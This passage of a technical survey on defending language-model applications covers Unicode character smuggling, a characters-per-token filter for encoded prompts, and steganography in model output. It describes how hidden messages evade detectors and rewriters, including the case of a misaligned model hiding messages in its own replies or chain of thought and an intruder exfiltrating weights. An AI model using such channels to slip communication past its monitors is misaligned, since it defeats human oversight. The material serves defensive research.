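Step 5 matters partly because deleted characters can form again. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes how this happens in Java, which stores each tag character as two units called a high and a low surrogate. An attacker can place stray surrogates on either side of a tag character, so that when a program deletes the tag character, the two strays join to form a new one. AWS recommends repeating the deletion until nothing changes, and also deleting unpaired surrogates. Python stores each character as a single unit, so one pass is enough.

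AWS's corrected Java program has another fault. It checks for surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, which makes some valid characters look like surrogates. The program would delete some rare Chinese characters between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF. A developer should check the full code point instead, and also run the round-trip test from the tokenizer audit on the cleaning program.

The program also covers only tag characters, so it leaves zero-width binary and variation selectors in place. As an alternative, AWS offers a blocking rule that rejects the whole message, so it may reject ordinary messages containing a Scottish flag.

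Cisco published a detection rule that counts tag characters and raises an alarm when a text contains more than ten. One English flag contains six, so two flags in a message are enough for a false alarm. Conversely, the rule would miss a phishing email that splits ten words with one tag character each. A better rule ignores the count and looks for any tag character outside the three flags. (Cisco's byte pattern also matches the 240 newer variation selectors, which makes the rule broader than its name suggests.)

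### One text for the filter, the model and the log

The filter, the model and the log should all receive the same canonical text. If the filter checks a cleaned copy while the model receives the original, hidden instructions reach the model unexamined. The reverse can be just as bad. If a blocked word contains an invisible character, a filter that checks the original misses the word, and cleaning then removes the character, so the model receives the blocked word intact.

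Some tokenizers normalize text themselves, as XGLM's does with NFKC, so a filter that runs before the tokenizer may check different characters from those the model receives. Developers can prevent this by applying the same normalization before the filter, so that the tokenizer has nothing left to change.

Skeletons don't violate this principle as long as the filter computes them from the canonical text and applies its decision to that text. The filter then uses the skeletons to find suspicious words, while the model still receives Russian text in Cyrillic.

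When text arrives in pieces, the software has to assemble the prompt first, then normalize each stretch of text between reserved tokens separately. This takes little computation because, according to the Unicode Consortium, a program only needs to recheck the characters around each join. Any piece cut from normalized text is still normalized.

The log should contain the original text, the canonical text and the Unicode version in use. Comparing the two texts shows what canonicalization changed, and a large difference in length can reveal an attack. Di Cristofaro calls a collection of texts faithful when four things agree: what the author wrote, what a reader sees, what the file contains and what the researcher expects the software to process. The log viewer should display invisible characters as visible codes, so that engineers notice them before copying a message into an AI assistant.

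### Evidence from a detector of AI-written text

The most detailed measurements come from a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested it on RAID, a benchmark that disguises texts in ways such as homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and paraphrasing. They cleaned the text in five steps:

1. Map homoglyphs with a table of their own.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions with ASCII characters.
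3. Apply NFKD, delete accents and recombine with NFC.
4. Delete all characters in category Cf.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

They trained the detector on either original or normalized text, then tested each version with and without normalizing the input. The table shows the share of AI-written texts the detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Input text | All test texts | Texts without a disguise |
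|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Original | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Original | Original | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Original | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |

Normalizing the input helped both versions of the detector, by 15.04 and 2.79 percentage points. Normalizing the training text lowered detection because it removed useful examples. Once normalized, a text with homoglyphs is identical to its undisguised original, so deduplication discards it, and the detector trained on normalized text had no examples of these disguises to learn from. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, this left 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%.

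Mady and colleagues report that normalization raised detection from 11.05% to 96.98% for homoglyphs and from 1.12% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces. These figures appear to combine two versions of the detector. The low scores belong to the version trained on normalized text, while 96.98% is the score on undisguised text of the version trained on original text. Using only the second version gives a fairer comparison. Normalization raised its detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for homoglyphs and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces, which is still a large improvement and eliminates the effect of both disguises.

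Three training runs of the same configuration differed by 10.68 points, so chance could explain some of the gap between differently trained detectors. The benefit of normalizing the input is more certain, because that comparison tests the same trained detector with and without it.

Normalization did little harm on English text. Detection of undisguised texts fell by 0.19 points in the version trained on original text. On other English collections with no Unicode disguises, mean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Normalization also made little difference against the other ten types of attack in RAID, including paraphrasing.

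These results don't carry over directly to a chat model. A detector only chooses between two labels, so it can tolerate losing information that a chat model would need to give a good answer. The same cleaning would turn the Spanish word "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato), and reducing repeated spaces would destroy the indentation that defines a Python program's structure.

The advice about training text needs the same caution. Training on homoglyphs can help a model recognize disguised words, which reduces a blind spot, but training on tag characters may teach it to read hidden messages, as Rehberger suspected had already happened. A developer could keep homoglyphs in the training text and remove tag characters, but would have to test whether this works.

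### Filtering by characters per token

Some disguises use only ordinary characters, so canonicalization leaves them alone. Examples include Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, detect such text by calculating

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

Disguised text has a low number of characters per token (CPT) because a BPE tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings into short tokens. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 128 tokens for 613 characters of English, a CPT of 4.8. When each letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, a CPT of 2.1. The filter flags any text whose CPT is below a threshold, which was between 2.69 and 2.92 for the four tokenizers tested. It adds almost no computation, because the server has to tokenize the text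 anyway.

They tested about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate, but each test of a single disguise used equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed twice the error rate.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy on Base64 | False alarms, at most about | Accuracy on reversed text | Reversed texts detected, at least about |
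|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 99.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% |

A rate of 0.8% can still be a burden. A support desk with 10,000 messages a day could get 80 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. The true rate may also be higher on new text, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

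Averaging over the whole text can also hide a short disguised passage. Suppose an English email has 2,000 visible characters and 30 invisible ones that take four tokens each. At 4.8 characters per token, the visible text takes about 417 tokens, so the whole email has a CPT of 2,030/537, or 3.8. That is well above the threshold, although the hidden part has a CPT of only 0.25. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest calculating the CPT separately for short windows, such as five tokens, and show an example in which this locates a disguised passage. They give no error rates for this version. It checks hundreds of windows in a long text, so a web address or serial number could easily cause a false alarm.

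The filter is much worse at telling disguised English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, which also have few characters per token. To fix this, the researchers also run GPT-2's tokenizer on the text and decode each token separately. For English, the decoded pieces add up to the length of the text. For Chinese, they add up to more, because a character usually takes several tokens and each token decodes to at least one character. For example, the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") take six tokens, so the decoded pieces are at least twice as long as the text. The filter can then treat such texts as foreign-language prompts rather than disguised English.

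This exception leaves disguised Chinese and Arabic untested. English text that contains invisible characters could also pass as a foreign language and escape the threshold, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits most of those characters into several tokens too. Canonicalization therefore has to remove them before the filter runs.

The researchers did not test the filter on code. Programs contain brackets, abbreviations, hexadecimal numbers and sometimes Base64 data, all of which lower the CPT. A developer would have to use real files to set a separate threshold for code, or switch the filter off for it.

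### Injection rates and general ability

None of these studies measures both a chat model's injection rate and its general benchmark scores before and after canonicalization. But if a program deletes every character of a hidden message, the model receives the same token IDs as it would without the message, so the attack can't succeed more often than chance. Visible instructions still reach the model.

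The effect on general ability is harder to predict, and an ordinary English benchmark would show little of it because most questions are plain ASCII, which normalization leaves unchanged. If canonicalization changes 2% of the questions and makes the model fail a quarter of the changed questions it would otherwise get right, the average score falls by at most half a percentage point, even though the affected users lose a quarter of their correct answers.

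A useful test would run the same questions with the original and the canonical text, and report results separately for the questions that canonicalization changed. It would need Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala text with joiners, mathematics with superscripts, and questions that depend on emoji. To measure the effect on attacks, it could reuse the earlier test for hidden instructions, with and without canonicalization.

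### Settings for four uses

| Use | Normalization | Invisible characters | Look-alikes | CPT filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English support desk | NFC | Delete, except in recommended emoji | Map in mixed-script words, compare skeletons with the blocklist | As a warning only |
| Multilingual chat | NFC | Also keep joiners and selectors where the rules permit them | Flag mixed-script words without changing them | Only after tests in each language |
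| Code | None | Replace with a visible notice, leave the file unchanged | Warn about names that mix scripts | Off, or with its own threshold |
| Mathematics | NFC | Delete, except for mathematical operators | Leave unchanged | Off, or with its own threshold |

The support desk can use the strictest settings because its customers rarely need joiners or other scripts. But NFKC is a poor choice for whole messages, since it would alter text like "1½ hours" and "20 m²". It works better on separate fields for order numbers and usernames. The desk should also exempt customers' names from the mapping, and move to the multilingual settings if it starts receiving messages in other languages.

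In multilingual chat, an unusual character is more often part of someone's language than part of an attack. The developer should therefore accept the small hidden channel that permitted joiners leave open, and limit what the assistant may do without the user's approval.

Coding tools need exact text because an agent often edits a file by quoting the passage it wants to replace, and the edit fails if canonicalization has changed that passage. A string may also contain a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space on purpose, for instance to test a filter. If a tool does remove characters, a notice such as "12 invisible characters removed here" alerts the model and the user without passing on any hidden message. The user can then inspect the original file.

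Mathematical text may contain invisible operators, such as U+2062, which marks multiplication between two letters. A program can preserve the meaning by replacing U+2062 with a visible multiplication sign. If another part of the product requires NFKC, the program should first rewrite 2⁵ as 2^5 and put a space between the whole number and the fraction in 1¼.

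## Removing hidden messages from model output

Hidden channels can also carry information out of a model. An intruder on a company's server could hide a password or parts of the model's weights in ordinary replies, and a misaligned model could hide messages for another program in its own text. Either could use invisible characters or choices among visible words. Canonicalizing the output removes messages hidden in invisible characters but leaves those encoded in word choice intact, because every word in them is legitimate.

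### How much each carrier holds

Each character from an alphabet of k invisible characters carries log₂(k) bits. The two zero-width characters in one of Graves's encodings carry one bit each. The 130 invisible characters that Li and colleagues found would each carry about seven bits, and the 256 variation selectors each carry eight, or one byte. The sender can add as many invisible characters as the channel accepts, since they don't change the visible text.

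Word choice has a natural limit. If m words fit equally well at some point in a sentence, the choice among them conveys log₂(m) bits. Usually some words fit better than others, and the limit is then the entropy of the model's probabilities p(t) for the next token t:

H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t), summed over all tokens t

The entropy of the next token is zero where only one token can follow, and three bits where eight are equally likely. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that the best schemes for hiding messages can embed almost as many bits as the entropy of the whole reply.

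The table shows how much text each carrier would need to carry a 256-bit encryption key. The figures for token rank and synonyms come from a worked example of a 67-token reply in the experiment described below.

| Carrier | Capacity | Length needed for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two zero-width characters | 1 bit per character | 256 invisible characters |
| 130 invisible characters | 7.0 bits per character | 37 invisible characters |
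| 256 variation selectors | 8 bits per character | 32 invisible characters |
| Word choice close to the entropy limit, Llama-3.1-8B | about 3.5 bits per token | about 73 tokens |
| Token rank | 1 bit per token | 256 tokens |
| Synonyms | 2 bits in 67 tokens | about 8,600 tokens |

Invisible characters therefore hold the most but are the easiest to delete. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) found the same tradeoff in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*. As a defence, they hid identifiers in documents so that an AI service could recognize a stolen file when someone uploaded it. Marks made of invisible characters, unusual spaces and homoglyphs survived ordinary handling and general clean-up, but not reliably when someone deliberately tried to remove them. When the wording also carried the identifier, the service could still recover it 97% of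 the time.

A company that uses such marks has to look for them before it canonicalizes the text, or it will erase its own evidence.

### Rewriting every reply, or only suspicious ones

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested both carriers on the same replies. Two models with about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, wrote 160 clean replies on ten topics, each about 64 or 256 tokens long. The researchers then tried to hide a message in each reply in three ways:

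- **Token rank.** The sender generates a new reply and, at nearly every position, picks the likeliest or second-likeliest token, depending on the next bit and a secret key.
- **Synonyms.** The sender and receiver share a list of word pairs, such as "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. A reply holds between one and four bits.
- **Invisible characters.** Two zero-width characters stand for 0 and 1, and two others mark the start and end of an eight-bit message.

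They succeeded with 155, 108 and 160 replies respectively. Synonyms failed on the other 52 because those replies contained no suitable word. The main comparison uses the 104 replies that could carry all three kinds of message. Each reply's clean version and its three versions with messages form a matched set.

The defence has three parts. A sanitizer normalizes text to Unicode NFC and deletes all format characters. A rewriter, Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, rewords a reply while trying to preserve its meaning. A detector selects which replies to rewrite using 17 measurements, most of which track how predictable the text is to two small language models. Suspicious invisible characters trigger the sanitizer regardless of the detector's result.

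The sanitizer destroyed every message hidden in invisible characters and none of those hidden in word choice. A message counts as destroyed if the receiver could not recover all of it. The next table shows the results when the defence treated every reply and when it rewrote only those the detector flagged.

| Result, out of 104 | Every reply treated | Sensitive detector | Detector tuned to about 1% false alarms |
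|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter was equally good in all three columns. With the strict setting, it simply never saw 103 of the 104 synonym messages.

Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies a day, and ten of them contain a message hidden in the choice of synonyms. At these rates, the strict setting would alter about 960 clean replies a day and stop about one message every ten days. The sensitive setting would alter about 34,000 clean replies a day and stop about seven messages a day.

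### Why the detector missed the synonyms

A message hidden through synonyms changes only a few words, and each replacement is an ordinary word that fits the context. In one case, the sender changed "crucial" to "important". All ten versions of the detector flagged the altered reply, but nine had also flagged the original, so most of the flags were probably caused by something other than the message. With the strict setting, the detector flagged one of 104 replies with synonym messages and one of 104 clean replies, which is no better than chance.

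Messages hidden in token ranks are easier to detect because the sender has to encode a bit even where only one continuation is natural. This produced text such as "pro Crastination" and "schedulING".

An overall score hides this difference. The researchers measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random text containing a hidden message higher than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The whole system's score of 0.90 is an average of 1.00 for invisible characters, 0.99 for token rank and 0.73 for synonyms, so a sender who knows the separate scores will choose synonyms.

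Dimgba and Williams simulated such a sender on 48 replies over four rounds. With deterministic rewriting, a sender who switched between hiding the message in token rank and in synonyms after each failure delivered the complete message in 12 of 48 cases in the last round, compared with six for a sender who kept repeating the first attempt. Every success came from synonyms. The difference between the two senders could be due to chance, since it was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

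Making the rewriter's choices random did not help. Over three random rewrites of each reply, messages hidden in synonym choices survived 10 times out of 312, and seven of the 104 messages survived at least once. A sender who repeats a message has several chances to get it past a random rewriter.

### What rewriting costs, and what it may miss

Rewriting also changes replies that contain no hidden message. In the four-round test, the mean similarity between original and delivered clean replies was 0.987, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But two thirds of those replies passed through unchanged, and among the rewritten ones the mean was 0.960 and the lowest value 0.924. The same model did the rewriting and measured the similarity, and no person checked whether facts or instructions survived. A high similarity score is weak evidence that code, a legal clause or a dosage is still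 correct after rewriting.

The experiment tested the sanitizer on only four invisible characters, all of them format characters. The sanitizer would not remove variation selectors or most of the unusual spaces that Raz and colleagues used as marks. An output filter therefore needs the broader list used to canonicalize input and a separate rule for spaces.

The word-choice encoders were fixed and fairly crude, and the models had at most about seven billion parameters. More advanced schemes choose tokens exactly according to the model's own probabilities, so the text has no statistical oddity to detect without the secret key. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReTokSync*, trained three detectors on 20,000 texts, half of which contained messages hidden this way. The detectors were right 49.4% to 50.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Against such a scheme, a detector used to trigger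 rewriting would flag text with hidden messages no more often than ordinary text.

Rewriting every reply should destroy most hidden messages, because the receiver usually needs the exact tokens to decode them. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes schemes that add error-correcting codes so that the message can survive some changes.

A message can also survive if it is encoded in a text's ideas instead of its words. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, encoded information in the kind of reasoning a model used at each step of its chain of thought. Across four model families, these messages withstood a strong paraphraser better than keyword-based messages did, and they did not make the reasoning less useful. A paraphraser designed to target the encoding strategy closed much of the channel, but a defender has to know or guess the strategy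 first.

An auditor can test an output filter by placing known messages in replies just before the filter and trying to decode the text that reaches the user. Each message must decode correctly without the filter, or a faulty encoder could make the filter appear to work. The auditor should also send clean replies through the same filter and report the results separately for each carrier.

### Checking how the model chose its words

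A provider that runs its own model can look for hidden messages without changing any text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random number then determines which one is selected. If the provider records the random number generator's seed, a second, trusted server can recompute which token an honest run would have selected. A sender who picks tokens to encode a message has to depart from that selection.

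The match is never perfect, because rounding errors differ between machines and sometimes change the selected token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is to come from an untampered run and flag the unlikely ones. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the previous amount, with fewer than 1% false alarms. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through its replies would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

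Checking a reply is also typically three to ten times as fast as generating it, since the server can process the finished text in a single pass. The method fits the threats in StegoGuard-LM well, where an intruder either controls token selection or replaces the reply afterwards, as long as the provider checks the text it delivers. But it cannot find a message that the model's own weights produce, because an honest run would give the same reply.

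### When the receiver reads different tokens

Tokenization makes hiding messages in word choice less reliable. The sender's model produces tokens, but the receiver gets only text and has to tokenize it again. If the sender's tokens are non-canonical, the receiver recovers different ones.

*Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "I'll call you this". Suppose the sender continues with the tokens " week" and "end", which together stand for the bits 101 (invented here for illustration).

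| | Tokens after "I'll call you this" | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | " week" · "end" | 10 · 1 |
| Receiver | " weekend" | 011 |

The receiver reads the wrong bits. Its model now has a different token history from the sender's, so it may calculate different probabilities and decode the following tokens incorrectly too.

The example has a probability of only about 2 in 100,000 at that point in the text, but a long reply has many such points. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) generated 1,000 texts for each combination of model and length, and counted those whose tokens changed when they were decoded to text and encoded again.

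| Length of text | Llama-2-7B, English | Swallow-7B, Japanese | Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 tokens | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 tokens | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of tokens were affected in any of these tests. If each token independently has a chance p of causing a mismatch, the probability of at least one mismatch in a text of n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2%, this is 18% at 100 tokens and 55% at 400, close to the results for Llama 2. The Llama 2 results may be somewhat high, because with the default settings the model often wrote out its markers for the start and end of a text, which re-encoding does not preserve.

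Some mismatches disappear as the text continues. In Qwen2.5 and Swallow, more than 80% of the tokens that caused a mismatch when the model produced them no longer did so by the end of the text. Both models often produce tokens that hold only part of a character, and later tokens can complete the character.

Without a remedy, about 10% of 128-bit messages were lost with Llama 2, 5% with Swallow and 7% with Qwen2.5. Jiang found losses of 4% in English, 11% in Chinese and 12% in Japanese with newer models. Most of the lost messages decoded to the wrong bits with no sign of an error.

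Losses can be much higher. In *TI-StegoAlign*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested two schemes with no remedy for changed tokens, and receivers fully recovered only about 73% of messages. In a separate test of 29,979 texts, 45% of those with changed tokens had at least three more wrong bits after the first.

### How far research has removed the obstacle

Early remedies removed ambiguous tokens from the sender's choices, which made the text less natural. Later ones are more selective. Yan and Murawaki's method tests each candidate token by decoding and re-encoding the text, and drops the candidate if the tokens change. The receiver runs the same test, so both sides work from the same list. The receiver can then recover every message as long as nobody edits the text, but dropping tokens still changes the model's probabilities slightly.

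Other methods don't change the probabilities. SyncPool, by Qi and colleagues (2025), puts tokens that begin the same way into one pool. The message determines the pool, and a secret key shared by the sender and receiver determines the token within it. In English, the method's capacity drops sharply because a single space is itself a token and nearly every word token begins with a space, so most words go into the same pool. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) avoids this by running the model on several tokenizations of the text, which takes more computation.

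Jiang's method calls the model only once per token. After "I'll call you this", the sender must choose whether the token ends at " week" or continues as " weekend". If the message determines this choice, the receiver cannot always recover it from the text. Jiang therefore uses the shared key to make this choice and the message to make all the others. The choice about " week" accounts for 0.21 bits, and all such choices at that step account for 0.36 of the 3.48 bits available.

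The next table gives Jiang's results for Llama-3.1-8B in English, with the sender choosing among the 4,096 most likely tokens. The third column shows how far the choices depart from the model's normal probabilities (the KL divergence, in nats). A value of zero means the text follows those probabilities exactly.

| Remedy | Bits per token | Departure per token | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0 | Some messages are lost |
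| Drop every token that begins another | 5.55 | 1.02 | Unnatural text |
| Drop tokens that re-encode differently | 3.69 | 0.004 | Slow, small statistical trace |
| Pool related tokens | 0.49 | 0 | Very low capacity in English |
| Run the model on several tokenizations | 3.71 | 0 | More computation |
| Let the key decide where tokens end | 3.35 | 0 | Slightly lower capacity |

The receiver recovered all 1,800 messages in the main test of Jiang's method, which covered English, Chinese and Japanese. The method loses 7.0% to 9.0% of the entropy. Jiang proves that no scheme can lose less if it works without errors for every model, preserves the probabilities and runs the model only on the sender's own tokens.

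In *ReTokSync* (2026), the sender re-encodes the text after every token and, if the tokens have changed, continues from the state the receiver will reach. A mismatch then damages a few bits instead of the rest of the message. Receivers recovered more than 99.7% of bits, and a second text corrected the remainder. This added less than 2% to the running time in English.

*TI-StegoAlign* trains the model itself to write text that survives re-encoding. Receivers recovered every message in 52,300 texts, but the texts carried only half a bit per word. Three detectors still identified texts with messages 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

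Differences between machines are a second obstacle to hidden messages, because even small shifts in the calculated probabilities can corrupt a message (*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, 2026). A defender should not rely on this either, because the scheme in Fleshman's *STEALTH* (2026) decoded every tested message even when the receiver used a different model family and tokenizer.

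### Whether a less ambiguous tokenizer would help

On balance, a less ambiguous tokenizer would help the sender of a hidden message, but only slightly. If every text had only one possible token sequence, as in a pure byte model, re-encoding would always recover the sender's tokens. The sender would lose no messages and would regain the 7% to 9% of capacity that Jiang's method loses.

Ambiguity gives the defender little protection, because the sender can run the receiver's decoder before sending anything and discard drafts that fail. Dimgba and Williams allowed up to five attempts per reply, and only one of the 160 token-rank messages failed because of ambiguity. Discarding drafts leaves a statistical trace, but Jiang puts it at no more than 0.13 nats for a whole text, so detecting it would take many texts.

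Less ambiguity in tokenization would also make watermarks easier to detect. These are patterns in word choice that a provider adds to recognize its model's text later. Yan and Murawaki reduced tokenization mismatches in watermarked text from Llama 2 by having the model go back and choose another token whenever a mismatch persisted. For one type of watermark, this raised the detector's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.956 on unedited text, and from 0.843 to 0.880 after heavy word replacement. Rewriting every reply to remove hidden messages would weaken such a watermark, so a provider that needs both should add the watermark during rewriting.

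A defender gains more when programs exchange token IDs than when they exchange text, because a sender can hide bits in how words are split into tokens. Decoding the IDs to text and re-encoding that text already closes this channel, without requiring a tokenizer that allows only one split.

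## Choosing a tokenizer

The checks and repairs so far work with an existing tokenizer, but a developer training a new model can choose a different one, which might handle unusual characters better or leave fewer tokens under-trained. The tokenizer's effect is hard to measure, though, because two released models almost never differ only in their tokenizer.

When one released model handles altered text better than another, its tokenizer may not be the reason. Altıntaş and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same questions in ordinary text and in versions altered with typos, look-alike letters and other changes. Qwen lost 11% of its accuracy on the altered versions and Llama lost 19%. But when the researchers trained two small models that differed only in which of these tokenizers they used, both lost 26%. Most of the gap between Qwen and Llama therefore probably comes from their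 training or architecture.

The tokenizer's effect is also hard to isolate in text classifiers. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that classifiers with Unigram tokenizers resisted small spelling changes that misled others. But each model family comes with its own tokenizer, so other differences between the families could explain the result just as well.

### Fourteen models that differ only in the tokenizer

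To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, a set of fourteen models that each use a different existing tokenizer. All have the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding table. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. A token that appears in several vocabularies started with the same vector in every model that has it.

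The same number of tokens holds more text with some tokenizers than with others, so the researchers retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text. Their average results changed by at most 0.03 on the scale explained below. The researchers did not retrain the model that used ByT5's tokenizer, which had originally been trained on by far the least text.

The test has 4,941 items. Most are versions of forty easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", which native speakers translated and then altered in ways that occur in real text. The others cover arithmetic and science. The researchers kept only questions whose unaltered form more than 70% of the models answered correctly, so that a wrong answer to an altered version would usually be due to the alteration.

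They measure the damage as a relative accuracy drop,

drop = (A − A′) / A

where A is a model's accuracy on the ordinary questions and A′ its accuracy on the altered ones. A model that answers 95% of the ordinary questions and 45% of the altered ones correctly has a drop of (95 − 45)/95 = 0.53. A negative value means that the model did better on the altered text.

The next table shows the drops for homoglyphs in English, for zero-width characters in Farsi and Chinese, and for styled Unicode, such as full-width, circled and double-struck letters. The average drop covers all types of alteration, including typos, missing accents and mathematical notation.

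| Tokenizer | Homoglyphs | Zero-width, Farsi | Zero-width, Chinese | Styled Unicode | Average drop | Accuracy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 76% |
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 86% |
| BLOOM | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 83% |
| ByT5 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 80% |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 84% |
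| mBERT | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 85% |
| GPT-2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 84% |
| Phi-3 | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 87% |
| Aya | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 84% |
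| Tekken | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 85% |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 84% |

The names refer only to the tokenizers. The row for GPT-4o, for example, describes a small new model with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

### Homoglyphs and zero-width characters

Homoglyphs did little damage with most tokenizers. Zero-width characters caused a mean drop of 0.24 in Farsi but almost none in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that Farsi is more sensitive because some of these characters are used in normal Farsi writing.

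The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer improved by 0.11 in Chinese but lost 0.32 in Farsi, where only the model with Qwen3's tokenizer did worse. Half of the fourteen models improved in Chinese, and the one with Aya's tokenizer improved the most, so the improvement is not an advantage of bytes. It is also small, equal to about four more correct answers if the test used all forty questions.

The tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT normalize or remove zero-width characters, while the others pass them on. mBERT had the smallest drop in Farsi, but XGLM still lost 0.19. If XGLM's tokenizer deleted the inserted characters, the model would receive the same tokens as before and lose nothing, so the tokenizer probably replaces some of them, perhaps with spaces. NFKC cannot be the cause, because it leaves zero-width spaces in place.

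A developer should not rely on published descriptions for such details. Altıntaş and colleagues list XGLM's tokenizer as having byte fallback, but also report that it replaces emoji with an unknown token. They describe TokenMonster both as ignoring unknown characters and as encoding emoji in bytes. A developer can settle such questions in minutes with the encoding audit described earlier.

### NFKC inside the tokenizer

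Styled letters caused the largest drops. Thirteen of the tokenizers dropped by between 0.51 and 0.61, while XGLM's dropped by only 0.11. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC normalization before segmenting the text, which turns most styled letters into ordinary ones.

The test favours NFKC because NFKC can undo nearly all the styles in the styled Unicode category. On six changes that NFKC cannot undo, including extra spaces, hyphens between letters and upside-down text, XGLM's tokenizer did worst, with a mean drop of 0.53 compared with 0.45 for the whole group. Its drop on upside-down text, which borrows its shapes from other alphabets, was 0.87. XGLM's good overall result depends entirely on NFKC, because without the styled Unicode category its average drop would be 0.23, slightly worse than the group's 0.21.

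If NFKC is built into the tokenizer, nobody can turn it off for a particular task, and the model can neither receive nor write superscript exponents. Developers who run NFKC as a separate step get most of the benefit and can skip it for mathematics and code.

Normalizing text before the filter is also more important when the tokenizer has built-in NFKC. If the filter misses a blocked word written in double-struck letters, XGLM's tokenizer restores the plain spelling for the model. With the other tokenizers, the double-struck letters make the word harder for the model to read too.

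### TokenMonster's low average drop

TokenMonster, an open-source tokenizer with 32,000 entries learned from English text alone, has the smallest average drop, 0.17. It looks ahead and can revise its segmentation, while BPE replays its merges in a fixed order. It also avoids storing several versions of the same word, such as the separate entries many tokenizers have for "hello" with and without a leading space. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes its model robust, though they did not test this separately.

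Its model also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary text. Its accuracy on altered text is roughly 76% × (1 − 0.17), or 63%, compared with 67% for XGLM's tokenizer and 65% for Qwen3's. These estimates are rough because the average drop gives each type of alteration equal weight. A user who cares about correct answers may therefore be better off with a tokenizer that has a larger drop.

The drop alone can be misleading, as another experiment shows. The researchers used a published method that requires no retraining to convert the token probabilities of the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer into single-byte probabilities. The average drop improved from 0.26 to 0.17, equal to TokenMonster's, but accuracy on ordinary text fell from 86% to 65%. By the same estimate, accuracy on altered text fell from 64% to 54%.

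TokenMonster is also inefficient outside English. It averages 4.39 tokens per word across the five languages, compared with 1.56 for XGLM's tokenizer. In Farsi it uses nearly eight, the same as ByT5's tokenizer.

### How much the tokenizer matters

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size or training does. Their results support a weaker claim.

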